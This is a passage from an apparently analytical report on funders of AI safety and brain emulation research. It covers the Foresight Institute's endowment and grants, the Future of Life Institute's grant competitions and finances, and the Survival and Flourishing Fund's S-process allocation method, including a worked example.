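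Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons in the worm that are active together. He concluded that signals outside synapses matter more than most people assume. The figure does not prove this, because some of these pairs could be linked through other neurons. But it shows why a map without matching recordings can be hard to turn into a working model. No research team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each neuron and recording fast enough to catch each signal.

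### The falling cost of a map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At the zebrafish price, reconstructing a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, reached a similar cost estimate for the mouse brain in 2023. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the trust estimated $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne's version of the estimate adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells by computer, for a total of $8–22 billion.

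Payne leads E11 Bio, one of the focused research organisations that Convergent Research launched. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, is meant to make most proofreading unnecessary. Researchers alter neurons so that each produces a random combination of protein tags, which serves as a barcode. When the tracing software loses track of a thin fibre and finds a possible continuation nearby, it can check whether the two pieces have the same barcode.

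With 18 tags, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. A mouse brain has about 270 neurons for each barcode, so 18 tags may be enough to tell close neighbours apart, but not to identify every cell. At least 27 tags, which give 134 million barcodes, would be needed to have more barcodes than neurons, and still more tags to make accidental matches rare.

In December 2024 Payne predicted that E11 could cut the cost of a mouse connectome a hundredfold and complete one within five years. Even eliminating proofreading would leave about $1.1 billion in other costs, so the prediction also depends on cheaper microscopes and more efficient software. Payne expects light microscopes to do the imaging for a tenth of the price and new tracing methods to cut that cost by a factor of 10 to 100. If both worked, the total would fall to between $40 million and $110 million.

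Marblestone and Payne's 2025 proposal is even more optimistic. They estimate a near-future cost of about $30 million per mouse brain, or 43 cents per neuron. Both men have a stake in this estimate, because Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research and the proposal would fund a sister organisation to E11 Bio. E11 Bio released PRISM in October 2025 and put a dataset online the next day. It has shown its method in part of a mouse's hippocampus, which is still far from a whole brain.

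### What the Foresight Institute funded

The Foresight Institute lists Payne among its past grantees but gives no project or amount, so PRISM cannot be attributed to its funding. The institute also gave a grant to Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. According to its spring 2025 newsletter, *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology*, Boyden and Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota will develop silicon nanoparticles that make living brain tissue scatter less light.

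Microscopes can follow single neurons in living tissue only to a depth of about a millimetre. Making the tissue clearer would extend that depth, which would help with the shortage of recordings but not the cost of maps. The project is therefore well chosen, although the newsletter describes only a plan. Boyden was already known to established funders. He helped to invent expansion microscopy, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million over two years for his group to develop it.

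Other grants went to less conventional ideas. Catalin Mitelut is developing a kind of Turing test for low-fidelity copies of animals. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey wants to simulate how a brain grows from a single cell, instead of copying an adult one. Logan Collins proposes to swell brain tissue and image it with a powerful X-ray source, which he thinks could scan a whole human brain in about a year. Workshop participants estimated that the equipment would cost only $10–20 million to build, but Collins still has to show that X-rays can provide enough contrast to trace the finest fibres.

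The institute also paid Richie Kohman of Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, to develop a standard way of preparing whole mammalian brains for light microscopes. It gave seed money to a larger project to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. The worm project could be particularly valuable because the worm is small enough for researchers to find out what an emulation needs before anyone spends billions on emulating a mammal.

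Another grant paid for "a comprehensive report on brain emulation at human scale", according to the Foresight Institute. This may be the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, since Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman, who co-wrote it, are also grantees. However, that report names only the Fieldcrest Foundation as its funder.

### A $2 million endowment

The institute intended its restricted endowment for brain emulation, about $2.03 million at the end of 2024, to pay for yearly grants and eventually a grand prize for achieving emulation. The sum looks very small beside published estimates of the work:

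| Goal | Estimated cost | Endowment's share |
|---|---|---|
| Map a mouse brain with electron microscopes | $8–22 billion | 0.01–0.03% |
| Map a mouse brain with cheaper light-based methods | About $30 million | 7% |
| Build a lo-fi mouse | $20 million or more | 10% or less |
| Build a lo-fi human | $1–2 billion | 0.1–0.2% |
| Build a detailed human emulation | $2–4 billion | 0.05–0.1% |

The last three estimates come from the 2024 workshop, whose participants called them ballpark figures. The estimate for a detailed human emulation is probably too low, because it implies 2 to 5 cents per neuron, thousands of times less than the zebrafish price. Scanning a human brain would cost about $4 billion even with an improved version of expansion microscopy, according to the memo, and that excludes tracing and modelling the cells.

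If the institute spent 4% of the endowment a year to preserve its value, it would have about $81,000 a year, enough for one or two of its usual grants. It may be able to spend faster, because it classifies the money in its accounts as restricted to a purpose rather than as permanent. At $100 per neuron, the whole endowment would pay for mapping about 20,000 neurons, less than a sixth of a fly's brain.

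In 2024 the Foresight Institute was planning a $20 million programme of grants and prizes, ten times its endowment. It also announced that it would launch a $1 million prize, equal to half the endowment, for a lo-fi mouse emulation. The institute's list of major prizes in spring 2025 did not include it, and its 2026 *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* offers grants for emulation but does not mention a prize.

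The endowment is larger relative to current spending on brain emulation than to the cost of emulating a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and yearly spending is in the low tens of millions of dollars, according to the memo. A few grants could help a laboratory test whether a map and recordings from the same worm are enough to predict its behaviour. That is a sensible use of $2 million, but it would be basic research with a small chance of helping to make AI safer. Getting from there to emulating a human mind would take far more money, and probably more time than the institute expects to have.

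## The Future of Life Institute's grant competitions

The Foresight Institute came to AI safety through technologies it already found promising, such as brain emulation, whereas the Future of Life Institute started from the dangers. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and two other colleagues to steer powerful technologies away from very large risks. According to the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), it concentrated on existential risk because efforts to reduce that risk received "remarkably little funding and attention relative to their importance".

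This reasoning covers importance and neglectedness, but a funder who accepts it still has to decide what to pay for. Someone worried about AI could fund mathematicians, lawyers or film-makers, and the institute has funded all three.

### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that their agreement persuaded Elon Musk to give $10 million. The institute planned to spend about $6 million in a first round and keep $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising afterwards.

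In its 2015 call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview*, the Future of Life Institute asked for work too long-term, speculative or unconventional for public agencies and companies. It said that a good candidate for one of these grants would generally be a poor candidate for money from the National Science Foundation or DARPA. Yet the institute chose the winners much as those agencies do. Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, and a panel invited some of them to submit up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts confidentially reviewed the full proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked them. If ordinary peer review penalises novelty, this competition probably did too, but only among proposals on a subject that other funders mostly ignored.

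Reviewers judged each project's expected benefit per dollar, so they could support a project that was unlikely to succeed if its potential benefit was large enough. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money in a fund, and the institute advised the fund on which grants to make.

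Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, or about one in eight. Three projects aimed to have AI systems learn what people want from their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI that explains its decisions, Michael Webb of Stanford on the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff on human control of weapons. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how a system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated.

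The largest award was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). The rules allowed only a research centre to receive that much, so the award almost certainly went to a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy. The other 36 projects averaged roughly $155,000 each, often spread over three years.

### A second funder joins

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the good ones, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision.

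The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly at $2 million a year for three years. Suppose the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $500,000. In each of the last two years, $500,000 would have gone unspent, a total of $1 million out of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy could use its grant to pay for shorter projects, and its staff helped other applicants spread their budgets over three years.

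Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. In the first round he argued for 11 proposals, of which ten advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy thinks the ten would probably have failed without him. The procedure therefore worked a little like a champion rule, except that one enthusiast could only get a proposal into the second round. The full panel still had to choose it, which gave some protection against bad ideas.

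Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but had complaints about the process. The institute had led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong proposals than it found. The call had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but finalists later heard that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some apparently strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, and GiveWell suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. GiveWell also noted that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. That now looks like a serious gap, because deep learning produced the AI systems that safety researchers worry about most.

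### What the first round produced

By early 2017 the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to the institute's figures, which Open Philanthropy quotes in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). These figures measure research activity and don't show whether AI became safer.

The update also gave rough judgements of the projects, about a year and a half after they began:

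| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Training in reasoning | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

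The groups cover 29 of the 37 projects, and the first two groups, which are the strongest, contain 13. Daniel Dewey, who made many of these judgements, had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. He had low confidence in the judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Still, few funders publish an estimate of how much of the work they support would have happened without them.

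Open Philanthropy judged its own contribution more critically. About eight of the winning projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Six of those had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. But it thought the panel might have funded some of them without its money by making other grants smaller.

The competition may have mattered more through its influence on established funders. The institute's open letter was part of the reason a programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, a grant winner at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link with DARPA's programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no direct evidence. If the competition helped bring these agencies into the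 field, it made AI safety less neglected.

Open Philanthropy also became more worried that researchers were relabelling their existing work as AI safety. In 2015 the field barely had a recognised set of problems that reviewers could compare proposals with, so a skilled applicant could make almost any project on reliable software sound relevant.

### The 2018 round

To address this problem, the institute told applicants in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that it would reject ordinary research repackaged for the call and stop paying for any it had funded by mistake. Other funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but mostly to study the near-term problems of existing systems, so the institute also narrowed the subject to AGI safety, which still had little funding.

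*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten projects that shared $2 million, in grants from $78,289 to $276,000. One of the two largest grants went to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance, about three years before Dafoe helped to inspire the Cooperative AI Foundation. The other went to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a general AI. Owain Evans of Oxford studied how to break hard questions into smaller ones that people could check, and The Anh Han of Teesside University modelled what would make competing developers keep a safety agreement.

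The two rounds together used about $8 million of Musk's $10 million. In both, the institute treated a three-year award as a series of one-year grants. Under the 2018 rules, a committee could end, cut or increase each grant after reading the annual report. Yearly review protects a funder from paying for stalled work, but it is nearly the opposite of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's approach, which gives scientists time to fail. Grantees from the first round had said that true multi-year grants would make it easier to plan research and hire people.

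### Vitalik Buterin's gift

In 2020 the institute spent less than $500,000 and reported no salaries. The next year it recorded $670.5 million in contributions, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Nearly all of it came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

The institute could never have spent the whole of that sum, because the value fell as it sold the coins and while it held other investments:

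| | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Contributions recorded in 2021 | 670.5 |
| Loss on assets sold in 2021 | −123.6 |
| Investment loss in 2022 | −150.8 |
| Left after losses | 396.1 |

About 41% of the recorded value had disappeared by the end of 2022. Even so, what was left was about forty times Musk's gift.

The institute kept very little of the money. It passed $372.7 million to other charities in 2022 and ended that year with $11.6 million, according to its *2023 financial statement*. At least some of the money probably went to related organisations. The Lightcone Foundation (not the online platform Lightcone Commons) received $163.3 million in 2022, according to Siviq, a website that publishes charities' tax filings. The foundation exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation of the institute that starts new non-profits.

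In 2025 the institute received $45.2 million, 99% of its income that year, from the Lightcone Foundation. This arrangement appears to work as an endowment held outside the institute. The institute says on its *Finances* page that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no role in its decisions.

The gift had no conditions, unlike most of the money the Foresight Institute received in 2024. It allowed the Future of Life Institute to refuse money from governments, large technology companies and AI developers, including Musk's. But the institute now depends on a single related foundation. At the end of 2022 that foundation had $147.7 million, which would last a little over three years at the 2025 rate of spending unless investments or new gifts increased it.

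When the institute received the coins, it announced a $25 million grant programme, a small part of what it eventually kept or passed on. Part of the programme funded fellowships. A doctoral student in the United States, Britain or Canada could receive tuition, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research expenses, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. Over the full five years, that is up to $250,000 excluding tuition, much more than a typical grant from 2015. The longer term also gives a student time to change direction when an idea fails. The institute has also offered postdoctoral fellowships since 2021, and in 2024 it added doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance.

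### Grants and publicity in 2025 and 2026

The institute's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The figures below come from the audited Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the two years before:

| Spending, million dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
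| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

Grants made up 58% of spending in 2025, and marketing and communications made up 13%. The marketing budget was almost three times the size of the 2018 competition.

It would be a mistake to count all the grants as research, because many paid for other organisations' campaigning or publicity. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight awards to institutions. Notices titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) and *Talos Network* (2026) give the size of four of them, and a fifth notice covers the Foresight Institute:

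| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,950,000 | General support for research, policy and community work |
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | A "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | $487,000 | Reporting on AI companies and governments |
| Foresight Institute | $485,000 | The Existential Hope programme |
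| Talos Network | $129,000 | Fellowships for careers in European AI policy |

The other three went to CARMA, which researches ways to reduce the risks of AI and promotes its findings; a faith-based initiative in Utah; and HITRECORD, a company making films and television about AI. None of the eight recipients is mainly a technical laboratory, whereas most of the 2018 grants paid for technical research.

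The five awards in the table total $3.6 million, about 13% of the year's grants. The institute made many others through calls for proposals, so the table may exaggerate its move towards advocacy. But some of those calls were also about public engagement. One offered up to $5 million to bring more of the public into decisions about AI. Another, with a deadline in February 2026, invited religious projects on the race to build AGI, and the institute expected most requests to be for $100,000 to $150,000, according to Technion's *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race*.

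There is a reasonable case for this change. If companies are building dangerous systems faster than researchers can make them safe, laws or public pressure might reduce the risk sooner than more technical research would. Technical researchers also have more places to apply for funding than in 2015. But it is harder to judge whether a television project reduced the danger from AI than whether a proof was correct, and the institute has not publicly assessed its recent grants as frankly as Open Philanthropy assessed the 2015 round.

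Researchers had few ways to apply to the institute for funding in late 2026. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the institute called the field underfunded and hoped to expand its grantmaking. By October, however, it had no open grant programmes, and it does not accept unsolicited requests, according to its *Grantmaking work*. It also cancelled the autumn 2026 round of fellowships while it reconsidered the programme, and has given no date for a decision.

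### Reviewers and conflicts of interest

The institute keeps its outside reviewers' names secret, as most scientific funders do. It said the first-round reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some industry experts. Secrecy lets reviewers criticise a powerful colleague's proposal, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers had ties to the applicants.

Such ties were hard to avoid in 2015 because so few people worked on AI safety. Dewey helped to administer the competition while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and five applicants were current or former employees or associates of the same institute. A panel judged the applications, and GiveWell thought it had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. Open Philanthropy also disclosed its own staff's connections, including that two analysts shared a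 house with the head of an organisation that had applied.

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) requires directors, officers, committee members and staff to report a possible conflict. A director with one may explain the facts to the board but must then leave the room and cannot vote. The policy does not specifically mention outside grant reviewers. Under the policy, holding a position at a partner organisation does not by itself create a conflict.

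This exception matters because the institute has many related organisations. Its executive director sits on the boards of seven other non-profits, including the Lightcone Foundation, so the same person helps govern both the institute and its main source of money. In 2025 the institute also paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. The audited accounts disclose all this, and paying directors who do real work is legal. But the institute could easily reassure applicants by extending its written policy to reviewers and publishing their names some time after each round.

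### Existential hope

In 2015, the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defined existential hope, the counterpart of existential risk, as the chance of a very large improvement in humanity's prospects. If humanity has a 50% chance of a flourishing long-term future, and that future is worth 100 while every other future is worth nothing, humanity's prospects are worth 50. An event that raised the chance to 90% would raise their value to 90, and one that cut it to 10% would reduce their value to 10, even if nobody had yet died.

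A funder that worries mainly about catastrophe can support existential hope without changing its aims, because the hoped-for improvement could come from a treaty or discovery that removed a great danger, as well as from a new source of wealth or health. People who only know what they want to prevent may also find it hard to agree on what to build.

The Future of Life Institute gave the Foresight Institute $485,000 to expand its Existential Hope programme. The grant is among the Future of Life Institute's 2025 awards, but the notice, Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026), appeared on 17 July 2026. The money pays for ideas and discussion rather than for building technologies. It is meant to develop "compelling, actionable visions" of the future that can guide technology, with more participation from around the world.

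The grant equals about 13% of the Foresight Institute's spending in 2024, and about 30% of the money it had free for general spending at the end of that year. The Foresight Institute would have struggled to pay for the expansion itself, so the grant probably made the programme considerably larger. It is much less clear what the programme will achieve. One test would be whether a researcher, company or government could name a decision that one of these visions changed. The Foresight Institute's technology trees, one of which the Future of Life Institute also helped fund, have not clearly passed a similar test.

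The grant also does not provide independent evidence that the Foresight Institute's work is good, because the two organisations share many assumptions about the future and people in both belong to the same small circle of AI safety donors and researchers. A grant from a sceptical public agency would be stronger evidence of the programme's quality, though such an agency would be less likely to consider it.

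### Campaigner and research funder

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it has since pressed for strict regulation. This raises the objection that it should not also help decide what AI researchers study.

A campaigning organisation benefits when research supports its position, and it can influence a field by choosing the questions, without interfering with anyone's results. The call for religious projects, for example, asked for ways to avert the risks of rapid AI development, so people who thought those risks exaggerated had little reason to apply. Young researchers may also avoid conclusions that could upset a future funder. Even if none of this happens, opponents of regulation can dismiss good research because of who paid for it. Open Philanthropy had a related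 worry in 2015 that drawing attention to AI safety could lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grants to reduce that danger on balance.

The institute replies mainly by pointing to its procedures. Outside experts ranked the proposals in its competitions, and when applicants in 2018 asked whether it had an agenda, it referred them to the 2015 open letter and to a set of AI principles that many researchers had signed. It says that its positions come from its mission and the latest science, and that no donor influences them except Tallinn, who has one of the five votes on the board. It also says that it has no editorial control over the journalism it funds. Other funders are not neutral either, since AI companies pay for much of the research on their own products and have far more to gain from the results than the institute does.

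This is a good defence of the 2015 and 2018 competitions, which supported many kinds of work and took place before the institute became a large campaigning organisation. It is weaker for awards made outside the institute's open competitions, especially those whose stated purpose is to influence policy. The institute's influence on the research field has also shrunk as other funders have grown. The conflict would be most serious if the institute again became the main source of money for a new subject, as it was for academic work on AI safety in 2015.

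## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method

Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, also gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund supports the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life, and most of its recommendations go to AI safety. It describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations, and does not hold the money itself. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate company whose main client is Tallinn, pays the grants to businesses, while other bodies pay the grants to charities. Several donors took part in at least one earlier round, but Tallinn was the only donor in 2025 and 2026.

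The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each of its judges direct part of the money, rather than averaging their scores, and the donor decides how much each judge controls. A donor who cares about the far future may have to compare a mathematical theory of AI, a tool for screening DNA orders and a campaign for new laws. Hardly any evidence applies to all three, and well-informed people disagree about them.

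### How the S-process works

Tallinn, Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others developed the method, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation".

Applicants usually have to win a speculation grant first, a quick award approved by a "speculator", someone Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts to pick promising applications. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, which helps because a full round takes six to eight months. They keep it even if the judges later recommend less. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety received a speculation grant of $433,911 before the judges recommended $289,000 in the full round.

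The donors then agree on four to twelve judges, whom the fund calls recommenders. For each application, a recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. This marginal value normally falls as the grant grows. The first $50,000 might pay a researcher who would otherwise leave, while the tenth $50,000 might only add to the organisation's savings.

Recommenders discuss their estimates over several meetings and revise them. Meanwhile, the donor estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct another dollar. The software combines these estimates and simulates how the budget would be spent, so everyone can see how changing an estimate would affect the spending. At the end, the donor can adjust the amounts, refuse a grant or fund something the process rejected.

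### An example with two recommenders

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and gives two recommenders, Ana and Ben, control of half each. They put these values on each successive $50,000 for three applicants:

| Applicant | Ana: first, second, third $50,000 | Ben: first, second, third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 6, 4 |
| Policy group | 9, 7, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Brain-scanning project | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 2 |

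The software alternates between Ana and Ben, allocating $50,000 at a time. (One earlier round used steps of $1,000.) Each $50,000 goes to the applicant where that recommender values it most, given what the applicant has already received from either of them.

| Turn | Recommender | Applicant | Value to that recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory | 10 |
| 2 | Ben | Brain-scanning project | 9 |
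| 3 | Ana | Policy group | 9 |
| 4 | Ben | Brain-scanning project | 8 |
| 5 | Ana | Laboratory | 8 |
| 6 | Ben | Policy group | 5 |

Each applicant ends up with $100,000, including the brain-scanning project, which Ana thinks is worthless. Ben gives the project no more because he values a third $50,000 for it at only 2, less than he values a second $50,000 for the policy group.

If the donor had averaged the two sets of values, the project would have received nothing, because its first $50,000 would have scored 4.5 and all six steps for the other two applicants would have scored 5 or more. Even if the donor trusted Ana more and let Ana allocate $200,000 and Ben $100,000, the project would still get $100,000, because Ben would spend his whole share on it.

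Ana's zero would have had the same effect if she had thought the project dangerous instead of useless, so one judge can also secure funding for a project that the others consider harmful.

### Exaggerated valuations

A judge gains no influence by exaggerating every value. If Ben multiplied all his values by ten, nothing would change, because the software compares his values only with one another and the donor sets his budget. Under a simple average, the same exaggeration would have given the brain-scanning project $100,000.

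Ben could also exaggerate the value of a favourite project, but he would then spend his own share on it. Understating a project's value is more tempting. If Ana and Ben both love the laboratory, whoever funds it first has less left for other projects, so each has a reason to feign less enthusiasm and let the other pay. Discussion makes this harder to hide, and a donor who notices it can reduce that recommender's share.

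Applicants can benefit from exaggeration too. In an earlier version of the software, recommenders entered the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. Suppose the value falls in a straight line from 10 to zero, and the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 4. An applicant who can use at most $200,000 would get $120,000. If it persuaded the recommender that it could use $400,000, it would get $240,000. The formula cannot correct for this, so the recommender has to judge whether the larger plan is realistic.

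### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had expected. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, JuanGarcia (2025) sorted the 89 recommended organisations by cause area, based on their websites, and found that about $29 million, or 86% of the total, went to AI and about $2.5 million went to biosecurity.

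The twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with AI and concentrated authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with using AI to help people who have little power. The five largest recommendations were:

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (AI forecasts) | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
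| AI Policy Institute (policy and polling) | $958,000 | $584,000 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (AI risk) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (online forums and events) | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |

The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of these five. The tracks were less tied to subject than their names suggest, because recommenders could and often did fund applications from any track. Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million across the whole round.

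The tracks also had very unequal amounts to spend. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend $2–4 million per track, but the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each Main Track recommender and $600,000 for each Fairness Track recommender. Tallinn, as the donor, sets the value of deferring to each recommender, so his opinion of them probably mattered as much as many of their opinions of the applicants.

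The fourth column comes from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated judge that uses the average of everyone's values, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, so apparently many judges supported it but few ranked it first. MIRI got nothing from the simulated judge, though this may only be because the Freedom Track had already given it enough.

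The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the system favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". The clearest example is the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio. At least two recommenders publicly dissociated themselves from its grant, which would probably have led an ordinary panel to drop it, but it still received a recommendation of $667,000.

About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the organisation raised money elsewhere. For example, MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 by the end of 2025 to collect the same amount from him. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a higher valuation, because the software counted the benefit of the outside money. The fund wants its grantees to depend less on one donor, but the higher valuation favours organisations that can already attract other donors, and these organisations are likely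 to be less neglected.

### The Foresight Institute's share

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $175,000 for the Foresight Institute's general support, with $142,000 from the Freedom Track and $33,000 from the Main Track. The total equals about a sixth of the unrestricted contributions the institute received in 2024.

The recommenders' values can also show how the fund would have spent a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million for the benefit of other donors. The Foresight Institute would have received another $50,000 in the first case and $70,000 in the second, while METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 and $1,210,000. The recommenders evidently thought that METR could use much more money and that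 the Foresight Institute was already close to the point where they preferred other projects, a difference that a ranked list would not show.

### New subjects in 2026

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million. It kept the three tracks, with $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the others. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, of $2–4 million each. It planned to announce the main recommendations in September and the rest by the end of November.

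The fund had already set aside money for a particular subject in 2024, when it ran a round on hardware-enabled guarantees, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The organisers of the self-enhancement round hope that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI, a motive similar to the Foresight Institute's case for brain emulation.

Each of the new rounds has its own recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject. In the Harvard experiment, specialists gave lower scores than other reviewers, but that would harm a subject less here because its budget is fixed and the recommenders still have to choose its best projects. An unusual project could still go unfunded if none of the specialists likes it.

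### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a speculative AI project often work, or have worked, with the applicants. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, the third-largest recipient. Habryka, who helped design the method, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the fifth-largest.

In an earlier round, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it or join the rest of the discussion. MIRI's results are consistent with a similar rule, since 97% of its recommended funding came from the Freedom Track, where neither Bourgon nor Soares was a recommender.

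Excluding a judge with a conflict of interest harms an applicant less under the fund's method than in a system that needs a majority, because any other judge can still fund the applicant. But in a small field, the excluded judge may be the only one who understands the project well enough to champion it. Exclusion also does not address bias from friendship, shared beliefs or the hope of a favour in a later round, when the applicant may be the judge.

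Outsiders can check only some of how the fund allocates money. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, and the fund publishes amounts by track instead of by recommender. But it lets recommenders publish their own valuations, provided they protect colleagues who want anonymity.

In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Nine took part, of which it has named four: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All except the Center for Human-Compatible AI had received recommendations in 2025. Such organisations may know of a danger that the recommenders missed, but they may also be competing with the applicant for staff, influence and Tallinn's money.

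The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that some grants could do harm and that the company needs advice from organisations active in the same area. The panel cannot approve or reject grants, although the company at first told speculators and recommenders that it could veto them. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. Recommenders usually see how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only the company's staff and the donors see who said what. This confidentiality encourages candour but prevents an applicant from answering a rival's criticism.

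The company can also decline to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and it expects to do so more often if AI causes more disruption. This partly solves the problem of Ana's zero, because the company can now block a grant to a project that one recommender strongly supports and others consider dangerous. One recommender's support may therefore no longer be enough, especially for the most disputed projects, though Tallinn could still fund such a project by another route.

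### Too much to read

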